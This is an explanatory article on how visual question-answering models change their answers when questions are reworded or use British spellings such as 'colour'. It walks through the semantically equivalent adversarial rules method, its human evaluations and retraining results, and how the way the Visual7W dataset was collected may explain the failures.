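# Robustness of visual question-answering models to question wording and to American and British spelling

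## What is visual question answering, and when are two questions the same?

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer program receives an image and a question about it in words, such as "Is it sunny?" or "How many cats are in the image?", and returns an answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the free-form version of the task, in which people may ask whatever they like. They had online workers write three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and collected ten human answers to every question. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, point out that a program that does this well has to recognise objects, count them, name their attributes and judge the whole scene, depending on the question. Blind people are the obvious users, and Ishmam, Shovon and colleagues (2023), in *From Image to Language*, describe a phone app, Be My Eyes, that uses the language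 model GPT-4 to answer their questions about pictures.

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph with a tray in it and the question "What color is the tray?" The right answer is "pink", and a person would give the same answer to "What colour is the tray?" or "Which color is the tray?" The model that Ribeiro and colleagues were debugging answered "pink" to the original question but "green" to both of the others.

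### Writing an answer or picking one

VQA comes in two formats. In open-ended answering, the model gets only the image and the question. In multiple-choice answering, it also gets a list of candidate answers.

Open-ended answers are harder to mark. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues scored each answer as min(n/3, 1), where n is how many of the ten people gave exactly the model's answer. An answer earns full marks if at least three people gave it and a third if only one did. Before comparing answers, the marking script puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and drops punctuation and articles. It does not merge synonyms, and none of these steps would merge "gray" with "grey", so regional spelling can matter in answers as well as questions.

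For multiple choice, the same team offered 18 candidate answers per question, including the most common human answer, the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset, and guesses from people who had not seen the picture. Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) offered four in *Visual7W*. Their dataset has "telling" questions, which are answered in text, and "pointing" questions, which are answered with a region of the image. They preferred multiple choice because people can phrase long answers in many ways, which makes open-ended responses hard to mark. With four options, however, a model can score 25% by chance and can change its answer only to one of three others.

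### Two kinds of model

A task-specific VQA model learns mainly from one VQA dataset. The best model of Agrawal and colleagues in 2015 shows the usual build:

1. An image network, which had already learned to classify photographs, turns the picture into 4,096 numbers.
2. An LSTM, a network that takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, goes through "What", "color", "is", "the", "tray" in order.
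3. The model converts the picture and the summary of the question into two lists of 1,024 numbers each and multiplies them position by position.
4. A classifier turns the product into a score for each of 1,000 possible answers, and the highest score wins.

The 1,000 answers are the most frequent ones in the dataset and cover about 83% of the answers people gave. The model cannot give a correct answer that is not among them. Its input vocabulary is also limited to the words in its training questions, so any other word has no entry of its own.

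The Visual7W model, the one behind the tray example, chooses among four offered answers rather than from a fixed list. It calculates how likely each answer is, given the image and the question, and picks the most likely. But it too takes the question word by word, and it represents each word as a "one-hot" vector, a column of zeros with a single one at that word's place in the vocabulary. Shared letters have no effect on these vectors, so "color" and "colour" start out exactly as far apart as "color" and "giraffe". The model can learn only from the training questions that the two spellings mean the same thing.

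A vision-language model is a large language model joined to an image encoder, and it answers in free text. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides it into a visual encoder, a language model, and some mechanism that lets the second use the output of the first. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, build a particularly plain one. The encoder E turns the image x into a series of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector P maps each of these into the space where the language model represents pieces of text, which gives Z = P(E(x)). The language model f then takes the projected patches and the question q as one long sequence:

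p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here a is the answer and emb(q) is the question in the language model's own representation. In the version built on the language model GLM-5.2, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Nearly all of the system, then, is a model of text. (Other designs let the language model consult the image features inside its own layers, but the division of labour is similar.)

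The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it. The model could answer "Pink", "It's pink" or "The tray is a pale pink", so researchers who want an answer they can mark ask for brevity in the prompt. *Latent-Lens* (2026), for instance, has the model answer "with a single word or short phrase".

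The two kinds overlap. Ishmam and colleagues describe models that first learn from large collections of image–text pairs and then train further on a VQA dataset, and some early models already generated their answers instead of classifying. The difference still matters for wording. If a model learned English only from a set of crowd-written questions, "colour" may never have appeared in its training data. A language model trained on a large part of the web has had many examples of the word, which is a reason to expect less trouble, though not a guarantee.

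### Why a good test score can miss the problem

Developers use a dataset's training questions to adjust the model's parameters and its validation questions to choose settings, such as the size of the network. They usually keep a further set of test questions for the final score. Holding questions back helps them catch a model that has merely memorised its training examples. Zhu and colleagues used 50% of Visual7W for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

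It works for that, but all three parts come from the same collection effort, with the same kind of workers following the same instructions. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this is why developers keep overestimating how well their models will do in use, where people write sentences quite unlike the training ones. Suppose that one validation question in a thousand contains "colour" and that the model gets every one of them wrong. Its accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. If no validation question contains the word, the score cannot fall at all. But a British user who asks mostly about colours would find the model much less accurate than its score suggests.

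So a test of wording needs questions that are not in the original collection. The obvious way to get them is to alter the existing questions, but the kind of alteration matters a lot.

### Four ways to change a question

| Change | Example, starting from "What color is the tray?" | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "What colour is the tray?" | Yes |
| Other rewording | "Which color is the tray?" or "What's the color of the tray?" | Yes |
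| Misspelling | "What colr is the tray?" | Yes, if the intended word is plain |
| Change of meaning | "What color is the table?" | Not necessarily; the right answer may be different |

A spelling variant is one of two accepted regional spellings of a word, such as "color" and "colour". Two questions that differ only in this way are the clearest case of the same question, because both spellings mean the same thing in every context. They are also rewordings, if a rewording is any version that differs in words, grammar or spelling but asks the same thing. Spelling variants should still be considered separately, because evidence about rewording in general is of little use for judging their effect. A model could handle every British spelling and still make mistakes with contractions, or the reverse.

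Other rewordings need more judgement. "Who's holding the baby?" can safely replace "Who is holding the baby?" Swapping "What" for "Which" is safe before a noun like "color", but it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", which Ribeiro and colleagues reject as unnatural. They also tried "What color is it?" on the tray photograph and judged it close enough to be useful, which is a looser standard than strict sameness. Two questions are strictly the same if their right answers never differ on any image. "What color is it?" does not meet this standard because "it" could mean more than one thing in some pictures, so the rewording works only where the picture makes the reference obvious. Matching right answers on one image are not enough, since two different objects, such as the tray and the napkin, may both be pink.

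Misspellings are errors, and some make the question unintelligible. Ribeiro and colleagues quote an example from earlier work in which "has" becomes "haL" in "What has been the result of this publicity?" They consider the altered question nonsense, though many readers would guess the word. A good system should handle typing errors that a person would see through. But failing on such an error is a different and more forgivable fault than failing on "colour", which is a correct British spelling.

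With the last kind of change, a model that keeps its answer may well be wrong. Changing one word is enough, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of adding "not". Such edits are a useful control, because a model that answered "pink" to every question would look flawless on the first two rows of the table.

Studies of "phrasing" do not always distinguish rewording a question from asking a new one. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) call their benchmark phrasing-controlled, and it does include several differently phrased questions for each image. But these are new, deliberately harder questions, and some are unrelated to the original text. Worse performance on them therefore does not show whether a model would answer an original question consistently if it were reworded.

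### Oversensitivity and language priors

A model shows *oversensitivity* when its answer changes although the meaning of the question has not. Ribeiro and colleagues take the term from Jia and Liang (2017). The tray model has this fault.

This is easily confused with a better-known fault of VQA models, their reliance on *language priors*, where the answer follows from the question and the image hardly matters. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answer "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to "what color is". *Residual Decoding* (2026) formally defines the language prior as P(y | x), the probability of an output y given the text x without the image.

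Datasets can lead models to rely on the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is" in the 2015 VQA dataset. Kafle and Kanan found 73 questions in the same dataset that ask "What color are the trees?", and for 70 of them the majority answer is "green". When the question predicts the answer this well, a model can ignore the picture with little penalty during training, as *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) explains. The model then does acceptably on a benchmark with the same answer patterns but fails when a picture shows something unusual, such as brown grass. Vision-language models can have the same fault. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, illustrate it with a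 beach scene in which the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. Asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may answer "volleyball" because the sentence suggests it.

To detect a language prior, researchers change or remove the image and leave the question alone. Goyal and colleagues paired each question with two similar photographs that need different answers. Lee and colleagues run the same model on the same text with no image, as a "blind control". Neither method changes the wording, and neither does the test that Agrawal and colleagues built in 2017. They rearranged existing questions so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test, but they also made sure that about 98% or more of the content words in the test questions appear in the training questions. A model could pass all of these checks and still fail on a question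 that contains the spelling "colour". To detect oversensitivity, researchers have to keep the image fixed and change the words.

One model can have both faults. Shown a photograph of a pink tray and another of a green tray, a model might answer "pink" to "What color is the tray?" both times and "green" to "What colour is the tray?" both times. It ignores the image and also changes its answer with the spelling. This combination is plausible because a model that takes its answer mainly from the words may change that answer when the words change. But either fault can occur without the other. For example, a model that answers "white" to every question about colour has an extreme language prior but is perfectly consistent.

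The real tray example does not show which of these was at work. "Green" is among the ten most popular answers in the 2015 VQA dataset and "pink" is not. This would fit a model that used the picture when the question began "What color" and otherwise answered with a common colour. The evidence is weak, though, because the tray model was trained on Visual7W and chose among four offered answers. Asking the same three questions about a tray of another colour would give stronger evidence.

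## How were the failures on "Which" and "colour" found?

Ribeiro and colleagues set out to build a general method for finding oversensitivity in any model that takes text as input, not to test British spelling. Their program automatically rewords questions, gives each rewording to the model and collects the ones that change its answer. It then generalises these into search-and-replace rules. The program found the failures on "Which" and "colour" this way, along with failures on some contractions.

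The idea comes from image recognition. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues' conference slides, an image classifier labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after noise too faint for a person to see is added. Text has no direct counterpart, because readers can see every change to a sentence and a single word can alter its meaning. The team therefore required that changes preserve the meaning of the text, rather than be too small to see. They consider this the more practical problem, because an ordinary user may well type "Which color", while carefully chosen noise rarely appears in a photograph unless an attacker adds it.

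Their program needs the model's answers but not its parameters or internal calculations, so the team could use it on three quite different systems: the Visual7W model, a model that answers questions about a paragraph of text, and a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In each case they started only from examples that the model got right, so any change of answer was a new mistake.

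They call a single successful rewording a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) and define it like this:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′); otherwise 0

Here x is the original question, x′ is the rewording, and f(x) is the model's answer (the image stays the same). SemEq is 1 when the two questions mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. Checking whether the answers differ is trivial, so nearly all the difficulty is in getting a computer to decide whether the questions mean the same thing.

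### Rewording by translation

The team generated rewordings by pivoting, a technique that *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata, 2017) had adapted to neural translation systems. Two English phrases that share a translation in another language probably mean roughly the same thing. A program can therefore translate an English sentence into French, translate the French back in several ways, and treat the results as paraphrases.

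Ribeiro and colleagues trained translation systems between English and Portuguese on 2 million sentence pairs, and between English and French on 1 million. Their program translates a sentence into both languages and back, then combines the probabilities from the two back-translations. In the slides' example, "Good movie!" becomes "Bom filme!" in Portuguese and "Bon film!" in French. In the translation back to English, "Good movie" has a probability of 0.35, "Good film" 0.34, "Great movie" 0.1 and "Movie good" 0.001. "Movie good" gets a low probability because a translation system also learns what normal English looks like. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the technique partly for this reason, as methods that compare sentences by their vectors do not explicitly penalise unnatural wording.

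But these probabilities are not comparable from one sentence to another. A sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them, so each gets a small share. In the slides, the single word "good" comes back as "good" with probability 0.7 and as "great" with 0.2. Going by the raw numbers, "great" is twice as good a paraphrase of "good" as "Great movie" is of "Good movie", even though the substitution is identical. The team corrected for this by dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

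S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′, and P(x | x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. Both substitutions now score 0.29 (0.1/0.35 and 0.2/0.7), while "Good film" scores 0.97. The minimum caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more probable than the original.

Two questions count as equivalent if S is at least a threshold τ. To set τ, the team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether candidate rewordings kept the meaning. The team then chose the value that best separated the good candidates from the bad ones, by minimising the entropy of the two groups so that each was as uniform as possible. The chosen value, τ = 0.0008, is very lenient, because a rewording can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

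For each question, the program generates a set of rewordings and tries them on the model until the answer changes or the score drops below τ. It can also continue and collect several adversaries. In the tray example, the "colour" version had the highest score, followed by the "Which" version, "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" The last is not English, and the team dismissed it as useless. The slides add that the model still answered "pink" when the article was dropped ("What color is tray?"), although the "colour" spelling changed its answer.

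### From one question to a rule

A long list of individual adversaries is tedious to read, and a developer may miss the pattern in it. So the program tries to express each adversary as a rule of the form a → c, which replaces the first occurrence of a in a sentence with c. Ribeiro and colleagues call a rule a semantically equivalent adversarial rule (SEAR) if it keeps the meaning and produces adversaries on many questions.

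Their running example is "What color is it?" Suppose that the model answers this correctly but gives a different answer to "Which color is it?" The program proposes rules in three steps:

1. It finds the shortest run of words that accounts for the difference, which gives What → Which.
2. It adds neighbouring words as context, which gives What color → Which color.
3. It replaces some of the words with part-of-speech tags, which are labels for grammatical categories. This gives What NOUN → Which NOUN, and also WP color → Which color, where WP stands for a pronoun such as "what" or "who".

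A tag can appear on the right of the arrow only if it matches one on the left. Otherwise the program could not determine which noun to put there.

The context is necessary because What → Which is too broad. The program keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces are equivalent to the originals, or in symbols:

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.1

where r(x) is the question after the rule has changed it. What → Which fails this test, because besides "Which is he doing?" it produces "Which is the person looking at?" and "Which was I thinking?" What NOUN → Which NOUN leaves those questions alone, because the word after "What" is a verb. It still changes "What color", "What kind" and "What type", where "Which" is fine.

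What color → Which color is also a reasonable rule, but it adds nothing. Every question it changes is one that What NOUN → Which NOUN changes in exactly the same way. The program deals with such overlaps when it picks the final set. It assumes that a person will look at only a limited number of rules, B, and searches for the set R of that size with the largest value of

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

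For each question x, this takes the highest equivalence score among the rules in the set that change the model's answer, then adds up these scores over all questions. A rule therefore contributes a lot if it changes many answers with close rewordings, but little if other rules in the set already change the same answers.

Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The program therefore uses a greedy method, repeatedly adding the rule that increases the total most. In an invented example, What NOUN → Which NOUN breaks 40 answers with a score of 0.5 each, for a total of 20, and color → colour breaks 20 answers with a score of 0.9 each, for a total of 18. Five answers are in both groups. The program takes the "Which" rule first. The "colour" rule would then add 13.5 for the 15 new answers and 2 for the higher scores on the five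 shared ones, or 15.5 altogether, while What color → Which color would add nothing.

The greedy choice can miss the best set, but it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum total. Mathematicians have proved this bound for totals that are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns. The total here is submodular because a rule never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it.

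Finally, a person reviews the chosen rules and discards any that are not really bugs. This partly makes up for mistakes in the equivalence score. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro (2018) also justifies this step by pointing out that a rule can be harmless in one task but not in another. Changing "is" to "was" in a question about a photograph does not change the right answer, but it can in a question about a paragraph that discusses both the past and the present.

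### The four rules

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the search on the multiple-choice Visual7W model, using the code and default settings of its original developers. This was not a very accurate model by today's standards. It got 44.4% of the validation questions wrong, even with only four answers to choose from. Of the answers it got right, these rules turned the following shares into wrong ones:

| Rule | Right answers that became wrong | Examples |
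|---|---|---|
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | "Which kind of floor is it?": wood → marble; "Which color is the jet?": gray → white |
| WP VBZ → WP's (a pronoun such as "what" or "who" with "is" or "has") | 3.3% | "What's been cut?": cake → pizza; "Who's holding the baby": woman → man |
| color → colour | 2.2% | "What colour is the tray?": pink → green; "What colour is the jet?": gray → blue |
| ADV is → ADV's (an adverb such as "where" or "how" with "is") | 2.1% | "Where's the jet?": sky → airport; "How's the desk?": messy → empty |

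The four rules together turned more than 10% of the model's right answers into wrong ones, which the team describes as a critical concern for anyone considering deploying the model. The percentages are out of all the questions the model first got right, including those a rule does not apply to. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post about the work, objects that the 2.2% for "colour" could therefore mean that the model fails on every question where that spelling appears.

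The wrong answers are fairly sensible guesses. Jets are often white, people do cut pizza, and an airport is a natural place for a jet. As with the tray, this would fit a model that falls back on typical answers when the wording is unfamiliar. However, the team picked these examples as illustrations, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice test are written to sound plausible. The model also had no single fallback for colours, since it answered "white" when asked "Which color" about the jet and "blue" when asked "What colour".

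Ribeiro and colleagues attribute two of the four failures to the training data, which had no questions beginning with "Which" and probably reflected American spelling. They do not explain the failures on contractions.

Sensitivity to "Which" and "What's" was not peculiar to VQA. In a model that answers questions about a paragraph, replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun turned 1% of the right answers wrong. The figure was 2% for contracting "What is" to "What's" and for starting the question with "So what" or "And what", and 3% for adding a second question mark. When asked "How long is the Rhine??", the model changed its answer from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000", which is the population of Cologne. However, none of the rules that the team lists for the paragraph model involves regional spelling.

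### Why did the search try "colour" at all?

The program can test only the rewordings that its translation systems produce. The French "couleur" and the Portuguese "cor" can each be translated as either "color" or "colour", so the spelling a system produces when translating back into English depends on the English text in its training data.

Much of that text was probably in British English. Ribeiro and colleagues took their sentence pairs from "EuroParl, news, and other sources". Europarl is a collection of translated debates from the European Parliament, and the *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* contains 1,960,407 Portuguese–English sentence pairs. Europarl could have supplied nearly all of the 2 million Portuguese pairs that the team used, although they do not give the proportions. European Union institutions generally write in British English. The 2011 edition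 of the European Commission's *English Style Guide* requires spellings such as "travelling", "metre" and "paralyse", and the 2023 edition recommends Irish and British English as a general rule.

The search therefore probably proposed the British spelling because "colour" was more common than "color" in the translation systems' training data. Ribeiro and colleagues do not discuss this inference. The style guides are the Commission's rather than the Parliament's, and a count of the two spellings in the training data would be much better evidence. But the inference fits the tray example. If the systems gave "colour" a higher probability than "color", the British version of a question could score higher than the original, and S would reach its cap of 1. "What colour is the tray?" had the highest score of the four adversaries. The installation steps for *sears*, the team's released code, include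 downloading the translation models, so it should be possible to run a few hundred questions containing "color" through them and count the spellings in the output.

If the inference is right, the discovery involved some luck. Translation systems trained on American film subtitles might never have proposed "colour", and the VQA model's fault would have gone unnoticed. A similar search today would probably use a large language model to write the paraphrases, which could make "colour" less likely to come up. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that American forms outnumber British ones in all six pretraining collections they examined, and that language models mostly write American English unless the prompt asks for something else.

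For the same reason, the lack of a rule for "grey", "tyre" or "centre" does not show that the Visual7W model could handle these spellings. The translation systems may not have proposed them, or too few validation questions may have contained the words for a rule to make the final set.

### Could people have found the failures by hand?

The team ran two studies to find out whether the program was any better than a person with a keyboard.

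The first compared single adversaries written by people with those generated by the program. The team drew 100 questions at random from those that the VQA model answered correctly, and gave each one to three Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker had ten attempts to reword the question without changing its meaning, and saw immediately whether the model's answer had changed. Workers then picked whichever of their successful rewordings was closest to the original. The team tested the program both with its highest-scoring adversary and with the one that workers chose from its top five as closest in meaning. At least ten other workers then looked at each rewording with the image and rated its similarity to the original from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). The team counted a rewording as equivalent if its median rating was 4 or more.

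In 300 comparisons, workers alone produced a valid adversary 101 times (34%) and the program alone 108 times (36%). The difference is negligible, especially as the comparisons involve only 100 different questions. Workers and the program together produced 135 (45%). The program's top-ranked rewording was often not equivalent to the original question, but its top five frequently included a good one, which people had little trouble recognising.

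The workers and the program also found different adversaries. The program's differed from the original question by 6.2 characters on average, and the workers' by 18.1. The program changed "What kind of meat is on the boy's plate?" to "What sort of meat is on the boy's plate?", which the workers had not thought of. A worker changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?", which the program did not find because translation tends to preserve sentence structure. Another worker expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", adding a detail that requires looking at the picture.

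The program's results understate how fragile the model was. In 127 of the 300 cases, neither the workers alone nor the program and worker together produced a valid adversary. In the other 58%, at least one of them found an acceptable rewording that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Some of these rewordings are not strictly the same question, since a median rating of 4 is below "exactly the same meaning". Even so, 58% is a high rate for a model that had answered all 100 questions correctly.

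In the second study, the team recruited 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing, and asked them to write search-and-replace rules that would cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning. Screenshots in the *Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) show that the interface displayed the number of mistakes the current rule caused, along with examples and their part-of-speech tags. Participants could try as many rules as they liked and submit up to ten. The team told them about 15 minutes should be enough.

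Each participant then accepted or rejected 20 rules that the program had found, one at a time. To keep the comparison fair, the team counted at most the first ten accepted rules. On the VQA model, the participants' own rules turned an average of 3.0% of the right answers into wrong ones, compared with 14.2% for the program's accepted rules. Combining the two sets raised this only to 15.7%. Judging the program's rules was also quicker, taking 10.1 minutes on average compared with 16.9 minutes for writing new ones.

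Part of the difficulty was expressing a general pattern. Only half of the participants tried using part-of-speech tags in their VQA rules. Ribeiro describes one participant who discovered that contractions caused mistakes and wrote six separate rules, for "What's", "How's", "Who's", "Where's", "When's" and "Why's". This used six of the ten rules allowed, when one or two rules with part-of-speech tags could have covered them all.

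The comparison was somewhat uneven, however, because the program could generate and test rewordings for every correctly answered validation question, while the participants had only 15 minutes. Nie also questions whether these were the right experts and suggests that linguistics students would have been a better choice. A linguist might well have thought of "colour" quickly. Still, the study shows that people with ordinary machine-learning training who debug a model by hand for a short time will miss most of what an automatic search can find.

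### When the equivalence score is wrong

The participants accepted only 8.69 of the 20 VQA rules on average. The instructions were to accept a rule only if it preserved the meaning, and every rule had already passed the program's 90% test. So by human judgement, more than half of the rules that the program considered safe were not. (On film reviews the participants accepted 17.32 out of 20, so the problem was much worse for questions about images.)

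Ribeiro and colleagues list three of the rejected rules:

- on → in turns "What is on?" into "What is in?", and the model's answer changes from "lights" to "the television".
- VERB on → VERB drops the preposition, so that "What are the planes parked on?" becomes "What are the planes parked?" and "concrete" becomes "landing strip".
- VBP → is replaces plural verbs such as "are" with "is". "Where are the water bottles" becomes "Where is the water bottles", and the answer changes from "table" to "vending machine".

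The most instructive rule, on → in, is bad overall because what is on a box and what is in it are usually different things. But it also changes "What is on the background?" to "What is in the background?", which if anything improves the question, and the model's answer still switches from "a building" to "mountains". That switch looks like a real failure.

According to the team, the score does not penalise changes of preposition enough and favours common words. The low threshold probably makes this worse, because it lets through rewordings to which the translation systems assign very low probability. The program's raw output is not a reliable count of the model's mistakes, because without the human check it would include some correct answers to different questions.

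The four rules in the table are much better supported, because at least 20 of the 26 participants accepted each of them. Nie raises the more basic objection that linguists have no precise definition of "the same meaning" and that the method relies on whatever its human judges consider equivalent. This could matter for a rule like What NOUN → Which NOUN, since "which" can suggest a choice from a known set and "what" need not, but it seems unlikely to matter for color → colour.

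### Retraining on the rules

Each rule is a mechanical replacement, so the team could apply it to the training questions as easily as to the validation questions. They used the four accepted rules to make altered copies of the training questions, added these to the originals and retrained the model on the enlarged set. They then tested the original and retrained models on validation questions altered with the same four rules.

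| | Error on the original validation questions | Error on the rule-altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4% | 12.6% |
| Retrained model | 45.7% | 1.4% |

The altered test uses only questions that the model answers correctly in their original form, so a model without these faults would have an error rate of 0%. Retraining removed about nine tenths of the errors. This improvement can't be explained by memorisation of particular questions alone, because the validation questions were not in the training set.

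The error on ordinary questions rose by 1.3 percentage points. Ribeiro and colleagues found this change statistically insignificant and attribute it to chance, since a model comes out slightly different each time it is trained from a new random starting point. They give a single figure for each model rather than the spread over several runs, so readers cannot check how large the random variation is. The film-review classifier offers some support for their view. The same kind of retraining cut its errors on altered reviews from 12.6% to 3.4%, and its ordinary error fell slightly, from 22.1% to 21.3%. If adding altered sentences generally made models worse, the classifier's ordinary error would probably have risen too.

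A more serious limitation is that the team trained and tested on the same four rules. The experiment shows that a developer who knows about the failures on "Which" and "colour" can fix them, but not whether the retrained model copes any better with rewordings that were not on the list, such as "What sort of" for "What kind of", or "grey" for "gray". There is some reason to doubt that it would for spelling, because the model's one-hot vectors carry no information about letters, so practice with "colour" does not help it work out "grey". Contractions are a more open question, since a model that has learned to handle "What's" might find "Where's" easier. A simple check would have been to retrain on three of the rules and test on the fourth, leaving out each rule in turn.

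## Did the way the training data were collected cause the failures?

Ribeiro and colleagues blame the training data for the failures on "Which" and "colour", but they are less certain about "colour", writing only that the failure "probably stems from an American bias in data collection". Anyone can check the absence of "Which" by reading the first word of each question in the dataset. The American bias is a conjecture, because Ribeiro and colleagues neither count the two spellings in the training questions nor cite anything about who wrote the questions.

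### Where the "Which" questions went

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions and correct answers in Visual7W while looking at the photographs. Zhu and colleagues took the question types from the "W questions" that journalists try to answer in a story, and added "which" as a seventh. Three other workers then judged whether an average person could answer each question from the image, and a question needed two favourable votes to be included. About 86% passed, ranging from 92% of "what" questions to 63% of "why" questions.

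The instructions for the telling task did not let workers start a question with "which". Stanford's *Write Questions and Answers for Images*, the task page for free-form questions, required workers to write eight question-and-answer pairs per image and start each question with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". "Which" appears only in an example of a confusing question ("which woman?"). The page also lists questions with two W words as bad, so workers had little reason to use "which" later in a question either.

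The pointing task had the opposite rule. Stanford's *Write Questions based on Images and Boxes* required workers to start every question with "which", because the answer would be one of several boxes on the photograph.

The released data follow these rules exactly. Zhu's *Visual7W Toolkit* gives the number of validation questions for each opening word. Of the 28,020 telling questions, 13,296 begin with "what" and none with "which". All 36,990 pointing questions begin with "which". So "which" opens 57% of all validation questions, but a model trained on the telling questions has no training examples that begin with it.

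*Visual7W* is a subset of Visual Genome, a collection of 1.7 million question-and-answer pairs. *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper on the larger dataset, could mislead readers about which words workers could start a question with. It lists seven, including "which", but the Stanford task page lists six, and Kafle and Kanan also count six types of question in the dataset.

The gap on "Which" therefore came from how the researchers divided the dataset, not from the workers' own habits. Workers were not allowed to write "Which color is the jet?" even if they would naturally have done so. Training one model on both tasks would have exposed it to the word, though perhaps not in the right sense, since "which" refers to an object in "Which pillow is farther away?" but to a property in "Which color is the jet?"

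The instructions narrowed the wording in other ways too. Workers had to be brief, and the free-form page said that the researchers would reject questions that used pronouns to refer to objects. "What color is it?", another of the rewordings that changed the answer about the tray, is the sort of question this rule discouraged. Some such questions got through, since "What kind of floor is it?" is in the validation set. But the rule may have made them rarer, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not mention the rule.

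### Was "colour" missing because the workers were American?

*Visual Genome* reports that 93.02% of the more than 33,000 people who worked on the dataset were in the United States. The Philippines had 1.29%, Kenya 1.13%, India 0.94%, Russia 0.50% and Canada 0.47%, which leaves 2.65% for all other countries. Britain is not listed, so workers there made up at most 2.65% of the total, and probably less than Canada's share if the table shows the largest contributors.

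This supports the conjecture, although it does not show that "colour" was absent. Workers in Kenya, India, Canada and the unnamed countries made up 5.2% of the workforce. The telling task has about 70,000 training questions, judging by the size of its validation set. If a tenth of these asked about a colour, all workers contributed equally, and everyone in those countries wrote "colour", the British spelling would appear in roughly 360 questions. The real number is probably lower, because many people outside the United States write "color" and the figures cover all of Visual Genome rather than the Visual7W questions. But a few hundred examples might well have been enough for the model to learn the word. If "colour" was missing or nearly so, something besides the workers' location may have helped to remove it.

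The instructions are one possible cause. They use American spelling, as in the sample question "What is the color of the light?", and include a warning that typos will lead to rejection. A Kenyan worker who normally wrote "colour" therefore had a financial reason to write "color" instead.

The spell check may also have contributed to the failures. Zhu and colleagues list a stage at which workers verified "spell checking results (from Google search)". Stanford's page for this stage shows two versions of each question and answer, with instructions to pick the one "with correct spelling". If the search engine ever proposed "color" as a correction for "colour", an American worker would probably have accepted it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and a search engine may well treat both spellings as correct.

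The instructions for one task also limited workers' opportunities to use either spelling. In that task, which produced some of the telling questions, workers wrote about selected regions of an image. The instructions, in a second version of Stanford's *Write Questions and Answers for Images*, include a direction to avoid "what color" questions. Workers did not always comply. Kafle and Kanan reproduce "What color is the horse?" from Visual Genome as an example of a region-based question.

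All of this would count as bias in data collection, but most readers would take "American bias" to mean only bias from the workers' location. The distinction matters for avoiding the problem in a new dataset, because recruiting British workers would not help much if a later stage changed their spelling.

Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report how often the two spellings occur. The dataset is free to download, so anyone could count them in minutes with a text search. Finding no instances of "colour" in the training questions would support the conjecture. If the word appears several hundred times, it was merely uncommon, and the model's failure to learn it would still need an explanation.

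### From a missing word to a wrong answer

A person who has never seen the spelling "colour" can guess what it means from the letters and the rest of the sentence. The Visual7W model cannot use the letters. It converts each word t of the question into a list of 512 numbers, v, as follows:

v = W · OH(t)

OH(t) is the word's one-hot vector, and W is a table of numbers with one column for each word in the vocabulary, so multiplying W by OH(t) picks out that word's column. The columns start with arbitrary values, and training adjusts a column only when its word appears.

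What happens to an unseen word depends on the vocabulary, and Zhu and colleagues do not state their rule for building it. There are three common possibilities:

- **The word has a column that training never touched.** This can happen if the developers build the vocabulary from all the questions, including those for validation and testing. "Colour" then enters the model as random numbers.
- **The word has no column, and the program substitutes an "unknown" symbol.** Developers often do this for rare words as well as unseen ones. The model receives "What UNKNOWN is the tray?" and would receive exactly the same input if the question asked about the tray's shape, using some equally unfamiliar word.
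- **The program drops the word.** The question becomes "What is the tray?"

*Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that 3,962 words in the test portion of Visual7W's telling task never occur in the training portion, and that 9% of the test questions have at least one such word in the question or the answer choices. "Colour" would then be one of thousands of unseen words, although most of the others are presumably words for unusual things rather than alternative spellings of ordinary words.

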